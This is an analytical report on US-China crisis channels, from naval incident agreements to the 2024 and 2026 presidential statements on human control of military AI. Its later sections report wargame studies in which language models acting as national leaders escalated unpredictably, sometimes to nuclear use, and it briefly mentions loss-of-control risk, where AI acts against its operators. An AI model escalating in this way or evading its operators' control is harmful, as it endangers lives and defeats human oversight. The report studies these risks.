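The closest models for the AI incident channel are agreements between rival militaries on how their crews will behave and whom they will call. American and Soviet naval officers kept one such agreement working even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States and China have several of these agreements, but in three crises since 1999, Chinese leaders or officials did not take American calls for hours, days or months.

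### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships often bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew several times past the American carrier Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, as Pedrozo recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staff needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate an agreement, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two navies' leaders signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements.

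The main rules were:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and do not hinder the other side's formations.
- A ship that is watching another keeps far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship or shines lights at its bridge.
- Ships keep out of the way of vessels that are launching aircraft or refuelling at sea.
- Pilots approach with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships.
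- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

American and Soviet ships in sight of each other had to explain their movements with international signals or special ones the two navies had agreed on. For example, "IR1" meant "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". A Soviet officer could look this up in his own codebook, so he did not have to know English or guess why an American ship was behaving oddly.

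The rules set no minimum distance. Soviet negotiators had wanted one, but the Americans refused. "Well clear" is as vague as some of the trade truce's wording, but experienced sailors largely agree on what a dangerous approach looks like. The two navies also had regular channels for disputing particular incidents. The complaining navy contacted the naval attaché at the other country's embassy, and delegations met once a year to review what had happened. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that banned mock attacks on civilian ships, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

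In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the Incidents at Sea Agreement six times in eight days, then reported two more incidents. The Navy's chief, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing that year's review of the agreement, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could then claim that Washington had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler recounts the episode in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

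Complaints at the reviews sometimes changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers, after the Soviets complained.

### Did incidents fall?

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. He attributed its success partly to direct contact between professional sailors and the lack of publicity. Lehman said the same year that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year before the agreement to 40 two years after it took effect.

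A fall of that size is too large to be chance. If incidents happened independently, a yearly total that averaged 100 would usually stay between about 80 and 120. But the figures come from the American side, and it is unclear how serious an encounter had to be to count. They also don't show how often the fleets met. If the fleets had met half as often, incidents would have fallen to about 50 even if nobody behaved better. Fewer meetings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Soviet navy was expanding. However, relations between the two governments were also improving in those years, and leaders may have told their captains to be careful even without the agreement.

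The October 1973 crisis is better evidence, because relations were very bad at the time. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo writes that no serious incident occurred between them, "thanks in part" to the agreement. The agreement was not the only reason, since commanders also had reason to avoid a collision during a nuclear alert.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were sailing through Soviet territorial waters and claimed a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross such waters peacefully. The agreement covered only the high seas, so it could not settle the dispute, and the next year the two governments published a joint interpretation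 of the law of innocent passage. The Americans had also insisted on leaving encounters between submarines out of the agreement. Navies can also ignore it, as when Russian jets flew within about 9 metres of the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in 2016.

Even so, eleven more NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

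### From the hotline to standard messages

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which letters between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think. The leaders first used it in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

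Governments with a hotline still need to agree when to use it, so in September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on events that required a message. Each had to notify the other immediately of an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. Each promised advance notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

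In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in Moscow, to exchange military notices around the clock. The notices follow standard formats, so the receiving officer knows what each entry means and can see if one is missing. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, a notice of a long-range missile test must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact at least 24 hours ahead. Handling routine notices gives the staff regular practice with the system, while leaders still have the hotline.

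In 2013 Obama and Putin extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Obama's administration used this route in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American presidential election. A fixed format helps less with such a message because, although both sides can identify a missile launch, a government accused of hacking may deny it.

### The US-China arrangements

| Year | Arrangement | What it provides | Main weakness |
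|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Regular meetings of officers on safety at sea and in the air | No detailed rules for the encounters themselves |
| 2008 | Defence telephone link | Calls between the two defence ministries | The other side must agree to take the call |
| 2014 | Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, signed with other Pacific navies | Safe speeds and distances, coloured flares and set English phrases | Not legally binding, and omits coast guards |
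| 2014 | Memorandum on notification | Notices of major military activities | Not legally binding |
| 2014, extended in 2015 | Rules of behaviour | Conduct for ships, and later aircraft, that meet | No penalty for breaking them |

Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the MMCA negotiations, argued in 2012 against signing a full equivalent of the 1972 agreement with China. He thought it would flatter a navy that was not America's equal, an argument that is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. His other objections have held up better. He pointed out that Chinese civilian agencies, not the navy, did most of the harassing between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009, for instance, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship Impeccable, and a promise between navies would not have covered the cargo ships.

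His most important objection was that the United States and China disagree about surveillance in a country's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it has economic rights such as fishing. Washington says foreign militaries may conduct surveillance there, while Beijing says this threatens its security. The Soviet Union, which had its own global navy, had shared America's interest in operating freely near other countries' coasts.

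The 2014 rules dealt only with safety and did not address this dispute. A year later, according to Marine Link's *Despite Agreements, U.S.-China Naval Risks Linger* (2015), American officials said there had been no encounters as severe as two from before the rules. In one of those, a Chinese fighter passed within 9 metres of a US Navy plane. An American officer who had served in the South China Sea reported "a professionalism that we didn't see before" among Chinese crews.

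The improvement did not last. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 41 metres of the USS Decatur near a disputed reef. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous ten. It later said that such interceptions fell sharply after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. These are American figures, and China calls many of the flights provocations. But the written rules stayed the same after the summit, so the decline suggests that Chinese pilots changed their behaviour because their superiors wanted them to.

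### The EP-3 collision, April 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. He and his staff tried to reach the Foreign Ministry and the military, but about 12 hours passed before an assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, met him that evening and blamed the American plane for the collision. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but it apparently played no part in ending the crisis.

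Events in 1999 had already suggested that the presidential line might not work in a crisis. In May that year, American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week.

Prueher ended the 2001 crisis with a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance. American officials said this was not an apology for the flight, while Chinese state media translated it with a word that can mean apology. As with the 1979 communiqué, each government could use the wording in its own language to tell its public something different, and this time the ambiguity helped free the crew.

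The MMCA was already in force, but the two sides did not hold a special meeting under it to discuss the collision until September, in Guam. They could use the agreement to discuss how to prevent another collision, but it did not help officials who needed to speak within hours.

### The channels cut in 2022 and the balloon of 2023

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing retaliated by cancelling talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing also suspended the military hotline, although the Foreign Ministry's published list of countermeasures did not include suspending a telephone line.

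The commanders and ministers were therefore barely speaking when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, and Washington said it was for surveillance. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and five days later its Defence Ministry said Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" for talking.

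Wei left office in March. Washington had sanctioned his successor, Li Shangfu, in 2018 and did not lift the sanctions, which Beijing cited when it turned down a meeting with Austin in Singapore in June. Austin had no substantive talks with a Chinese defence minister until a video call with Dong Jun on 16 April 2024, more than 14 months after he had asked for the call. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had met Wang Yi in Munich just two weeks after the shoot-down, so the governments could still exchange messages through diplomats, but the people who commanded their forces were not talking to each other.

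Military contacts resumed after the Woodside summit of November 2023. The countries' top officers spoke the next month, and MMCA meetings restarted in April 2024. Officers have met twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In November 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he and Dong had agreed to "set up" military channels. Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* noted that such channels had existed for years but had at times fallen out of use.

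### Why the calls go unanswered

One explanation is that Beijing suspends contact as a sanction. In 2022 it listed the cancelled talks among its countermeasures, and its 2023 remark about the atmosphere implied that Washington had to earn a conversation. Washington has done this too. After the EP-3 collision, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut back military contacts with China, and Hayward was tempted to do the same to the Soviets in 1980.

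China also objects to safety rules because it wants American forces to stop watching its coast, and rules that make surveillance safer may make it easier to continue. Chinese analysts have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. American commanders have a reason to stay further away if they worry that an accident could lead to a crisis nobody can stop. After an MMCA meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese navy praised communication for preventing miscalculation but again opposed "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

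During the Cold War, American officials proposed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement but rejected most of the Soviet proposals that followed it, which included closing some sea areas to American ships and limiting exercises. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy, 1991) explains that limits on where ships could go would have helped the weaker navy more than the stronger. A navy that operates near its rival's coast wants rules about how ships behave, while the rival prefers rules about where they can go.

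The other explanation is that Chinese officials lack the authority to answer. The armed forces report to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not to the Foreign Ministry, so in a crisis a diplomat may not know what happened. An officer who offers an explanation before the leaders have agreed on one risks his career. In 2001 the leadership also had to rely on the navy's account of the collision, and the navy had strong reason to blame the Americans.

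The length of a silence helps to distinguish bureaucratic delay from a deliberate sanction. The twelve hours in 2001 are roughly how long a cautious bureaucracy might take to establish the facts and get instructions. The fourteen months in 2023-24 were too long for that explanation, because leaders had plenty of time to authorise a call. The week in 1999 could be either. Leaders may also order silence immediately, so a short delay does not rule out a sanction.

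Chinese officers do sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Defence officials from both countries held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group by video on 28 and 29 October, according to Defense-Aerospace (2020). On 30 October, perhaps by coincidence, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and assured him that no attack was coming. The call corrected a false belief of the kind that can lead to miscalculation. But Li had nothing to lose by listening, because Milley was offering reassurance and not asking him to explain a dead pilot or a lost balloon.

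If Chinese officials leave calls unanswered because they lack the authority to respond, the two governments can name duty officers in advance and let them confirm basic facts without assigning blame. If Beijing is withholding contact on purpose, improving the hotline will not help, and Washington would have to offer something in return for contact or penalize silence. Either way, American officials should not treat an unanswered call as a sign of guilt, because Beijing has stayed silent both when it thought itself the victim, as after the Belgrade embassy bombing, and when it had something to explain.

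### The meetings of November 2026

The Crisis Communications Working Group, now called the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, met again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented China. The Pentagon said the two sides discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but it gave no details of any agreement. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, while China calls it the fourth, according to Global Times (2026). China's count fits better with the group having met in 2020.

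From 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai for the year's second session under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). They reviewed how both sides had followed the rules of behaviour that year and chose topics for 2027. These sessions are the part of the US-China system most like the old Soviet-American reviews, but Beijing cancelled them in 2022, whereas the Americans still attended their review in Moscow in 1980.

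The two militaries have still not finished the memorandum on crisis communication that Beijing announced in September. The White House left it out of its list of summit results, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. This time the delay seems to come from Washington. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. Experts it cites think the existing arrangements work for accidental collisions, but not for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described progress as slow.

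China did not make clear in its announcement whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define which events require a call. It also left unclear whether a commander who receives a call during an interception near Taiwan could answer without first asking Beijing.

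## Human control over nuclear weapons and other military decisions

An officer who answers a call from the other side during a crisis can explain why a pilot fired, but may be unable to explain why software chose a target. American and Chinese presidents have twice said that people should stay in charge of such decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed one sentence about nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. In Shenzhen two years later, Trump and Xi reached a much broader understanding, but only the American side has described it.

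### The Lima statement of November 2024

The White House described the Lima meeting in *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described it in English in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The two accounts match on nuclear weapons but not on other military uses of AI.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
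|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The presidents stressed the same need, in the same words |
| Other military AI | Both sides should weigh the risks and develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention |
| AI risks and safety | The presidents affirmed the need to address the risks and improve safety | No mention |
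| International cooperation on AI | The presidents affirmed the need for it | The presidents affirmed the need for it |

A Chinese official could therefore accept the nuclear sentence and deny that Xi had agreed to anything about AI in conventional weapons.

The Chinese-language report by Xinhua's 韩 and 杨 gives the nuclear sentence as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (ying weichi you renlei kongzhi he wuqi shiyong de jueding). This can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control their use. The second reading could cover more, since "use" might include steps after the order, such as guiding a missile to its target. But the ministry's English version follows the American sentence, so the ambiguity is unlikely to cause another dispute like the one over the 1979 communiqué.

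Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, took questions about the sentence after the meeting, according to the White House transcript, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he called human control a good place to start. A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join a declaration on the subject in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside a year earlier. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

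The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to it. Suppose an AI program examines satellite data and reports a 95% chance that missiles are incoming. If a president with a few minutes to respond orders a launch because of that report, the president has still made the decision personally, and the country has kept to the Lima sentence even if the program was wrong.

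This gap matters because people have caught false warnings before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess the warning, and the Lima sentence does not clearly reserve that job for humans. American policy at the time of the Lima meeting was broader, because the Pentagon had said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The Lima sentence did not commit China to that standard.

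### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Bessent described the newer understanding to CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes the interview at length. Bessent put the understanding in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
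- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. The third applies only to launching an operation, so it would let software run the operation once a person had started it. People speaking on television choose their words less carefully than treaty drafters do, but there is no text to consult instead. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

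Trump's remarks were vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the White House on 20 November he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He could have meant the military understanding, a separate plan for civilian AI, or both.

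The Chinese accounts mention no military understanding. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same words, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Both statements describe what the two countries should do, not what the presidents had agreed, and neither refers to armed forces.

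Xi had also been using the phrase for months. He called for AI to stay under human control in a speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. A Xinhua commentary on the speech links the phrase to laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and gives Chinese rules on AI-generated content as an example. The phrase appeared again in the Chinese account of the September summit (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*), so its use in November is poor evidence of what Xi accepted about weapons.

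None of these statements contradicts Bessent. Xi may well have agreed with a remark of Trump's, and his officials may have seen no reason to publish it. But American officials have only Bessent's paraphrase of what Xi said about military AI, whereas they could quote Xi directly when they accused him of breaking his word on the Spratly Islands.

### Three meanings of "involved"

Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The Czech outlet Volny asked whether a commander would have to confirm every attack or could approve a whole operation at once. A looser standard could require people to approve only the rules under which the software acts.

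Suppose an American destroyer near Taiwan has an AI-directed air-defence system, and 20 Chinese drones fly towards it at 200 metres per second. The ship detects them 20 km away, so they will arrive in 100 seconds. If an operator needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot, the ship can fire at only ten of them in time. A navy that expects mass attacks therefore has a strong reason to let software choose the targets. The table shows which uses of the system would satisfy each reading.

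| What happens on the ship | "Involved" means approving each strike | It means approving the operation | It means approving the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every shot | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The captain turns on automatic mode for an hour, and the software picks targets | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| The software turns on automatic mode by itself, under rules that officers wrote months earlier | Broken | Broken | Kept |

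Suppose Washington thinks a person only has to approve the operation, while Beijing expects a person to approve each strike. The captain turns on automatic mode, and the ship destroys all 20 drones in 30 seconds. Chinese officers watching on radar can tell nobody had time to check 20 targets, so they conclude the United States has broken the Shenzhen understanding. American officers know the captain gave an order, so they think Beijing has invented a grievance.

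The roles could equally be reversed. A Chinese commander sends 100 drones to search an area of sea for hostile radars. Jamming cuts the radio link, and the drones attack the first radar they find, which is on an American ship. If Beijing thinks a person only has to approve the operation, then by that reading it has kept its word, because the commander chose the area and the type of target. An American admiral who expected a person to approve each strike would see that the drones had selected an American ship without that approval.

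The two sides could also disagree about what counts as "major." A navy that shot down 20 uncrewed drones might consider the incident minor, while the navy that lost them might consider it major.

Even the strictest reading does not guarantee that the human has much influence. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery relied on their system's mistaken identification of a British Tornado jet and shot it down, killing both people aboard. The British inquiry found that the system had identified the jet as an incoming missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

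Some people are more likely than others to defer to a machine in this way. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. People with very little knowledge of AI tended to distrust the AI. Those who knew slightly more were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so trained operators may behave differently. But the result suggests that giving military operators a short introduction to AI is not enough to make human approval meaningful.

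### What each government's rules already allow

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose last revision before the events described here was in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or mass attacks under human supervision are exempt from this review, and the destroyer's automatic mode could qualify.

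China set out its position in a 2022 paper for UN talks on conventional weapons. It divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and listed five features of the unacceptable kind:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

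Analysts usually read the Chinese position as making a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features. On that reading, hardly any military would want to build an unacceptable weapon, and adding an off switch would be enough to take a weapon out of the category. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, provided that they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

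The two positions differ on the drones that lost their radio link. An American commander could lawfully use such drones if the weapon had passed its reviews and was designed to stay within set limits of time and area. Under China's paper, the drones would not be acceptable once nobody could suspend them, but they would not be unacceptable either, because they attack only radars and do not learn. A Chinese official could therefore criticise the American drones for not meeting the definition of "acceptable" and defend identical Chinese ones because they do not meet the definition of "unacceptable".

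Both sets of rules allow some weapons that choose their own targets, so each government could believe the Shenzhen understanding requires no change. Both militaries are also moving towards more automation. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before their opponents. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgment and accountability in the American military, but Congress had not passed either by late November.

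### Experiments on AI and escalation

Researchers have used wargames to study whether faster machines or AI advice would make a crisis worse. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND ran one such game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces with many autonomous weapons in a future Asian crisis involving the United States, Japan, China and North Korea. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended.

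Players also switched their weapons to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. A government that did this in a real crisis would be taking humans out of decisions as a threat, and if it had promised to keep them involved, the threat would look like a breach of that promise. But this was a single exploratory game, so it shows that fast weapons can cause unintended escalation, not how often they would.

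In a later study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries, choosing for each from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. They tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even from the calm start, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which governments would be unlikely to choose as an adviser.

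In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis in teams, and had language models play the same crisis separately. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices. When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the members agreed with each other far too readily, so a leader who asked such a model for a range of opinions might get the same opinion repeated.

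The models in both studies are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), though their makers have since released more advanced models. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for battlefield targets, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never gave in or withdrew, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

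Two of Payne's results bear on miscalculation. In 86% of games, the simulation made at least one action more severe than the player had chosen. The opponent saw only the result and had to guess whether it was deliberate. Deadlines also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a fixed end, but became far more willing to escalate when it knew the game was about to finish. A military that tested such a model in exercises without a deadline might conclude that it was cautious, then get much more aggressive advice when an ultimatum was about to expire.

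### What the simulations cannot show

The 95% figure applies only to Payne's game and does not estimate how often AI would cause a nuclear war. Payne built the game around nuclear crises, offered nuclear options and told the players to compete, which made nuclear use much more likely than in ordinary diplomacy. He had no human players for comparison, and people might also have escalated under the same rules. Nobody dies in a wargame, and the models had no generals to object or voters to remove them. Running more games would make the figure more precise but would not fix these limitations.

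None of the three language-model studies tested the arrangement that Trump and Xi reportedly endorsed, in which a person decides with AI involved. In Payne's and Rivera's games the software made every decision, and Lamparth's experts played separately from the models. An experiment could test this arrangement by giving some human teams AI advice and others none, with the same crisis and time limit. It would show whether people correct a model's aggressive advice or follow it.

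Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. He also worried that commanders under pressure would come to rely on machines unless somebody defined which decisions must stay with people. Existing experiments give a reason to take that worry seriously, because they show that models can be aggressive and inconsistent. They do not show whether human control of the decision would be enough to correct this.

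### What an unobservable promise is worth

Neither government can check from outside whether the other is keeping the Lima or Shenzhen understanding. Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show whether a person or a program approved a strike. Even an inspector who saw the approval button could not tell whether the operator had thought before pressing it.

This matters less if both governments want to keep the promise anyway. Leaders have an interest in deciding for themselves whether to start a nuclear war, and generals do not usually want weapons they cannot control. In that case, the promise is mainly useful inside each government. An official who opposes automating part of the nuclear system can say that the president has already taken a position, and negotiators can work from an accepted principle towards something more specific. This was roughly Sullivan's argument for the Lima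 sentence, and agreeing to it meant giving up very little.

It was low partly because the sentence required little. Sullivan himself said that nobody was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Downs and colleagues' warning about easy treaties applies here, since two governments can keep a promise perfectly if neither wanted to do what it forbids. American officials could learn almost nothing from good compliance with the Lima sentence about whether China would accept burdensome limits on drones, where speed gives a military advantage.

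The Shenzhen understanding could also make an accident look more like an attack if officials take it too literally. Suppose the destroyer's software mistakes a Chinese patrol plane for a missile and shoots it down, killing the crew. Without the understanding, Beijing might consider that the software had made an error. But if Chinese leaders believe that an American is always involved in such decisions, they have more reason to think that an officer chose to kill the crew. Washington would also find it harder to tell the truth, because blaming the software could mean admitting to a broken promise.

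That danger is smaller for the Lima sentence. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything minor, both governments published the same English wording, and the sentence specifies the decision that humans must make. The understanding reached in Shenzhen has a much wider scope and no agreed text, so for now it is a less useful guide to what either military will do. The two militaries could make it more useful by telling each other whether "involved" means approving each strike, the operation or only the rules. They could do this without revealing any software. They could also agree that promptly reporting a software error does not count as admitting a breach of the understanding, which would give the officer who answers the call less reason to lie.

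## The US-China AI dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials could use their new AI dialogue to work out what the Shenzhen understanding on military AI means. The two governments held similar talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, and the Americans left disappointed.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The American delegation wanted to discuss loss of control, the risk that an advanced AI system will act against its operators' wishes and they will be unable to stop it. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this concern as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. A Chinese state radio report, carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, partly supports their account. It said Beijing objected at the meeting to American restrictions on its AI sector, but it also described an exchange on technological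 risks and global governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports how each government described the talks afterwards. Washington called them "candid and constructive", using a word diplomats often choose when the two sides have argued, while Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

Two former American officials explain the Chinese response differently. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders cared more about using AI throughout their economy than about building systems with general human abilities, so they found talk of losing control "a bit abstract". He said they also tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was so uninterested. He thinks China had fallen behind because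 it lacked computing power, and that its researchers followed American work closely enough to know the risks.

A serious incident could change Chinese officials' minds if Sullivan is right. But if Remler is right, they understood the danger in 2024, chose to bargain over chips anyway, and could do so again.

Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but that it did not seem particularly interested.

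### From Mythos to the Washington summit

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic built Mythos, an AI model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. A model that could hack banks and hospitals was a much more practical worry than the one the Americans had raised in Geneva. Still, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said at the time that formal talks on AI governance had almost no support among American policymakers, who saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

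In Beijing the presidents agreed to start talks, but their governments described the agreement differently. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced a dialogue between the two governments on developing and governing AI, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. A protocol suggests procedures that both sides follow, while a dialogue commits them only to talking. Washington had issued no matching statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

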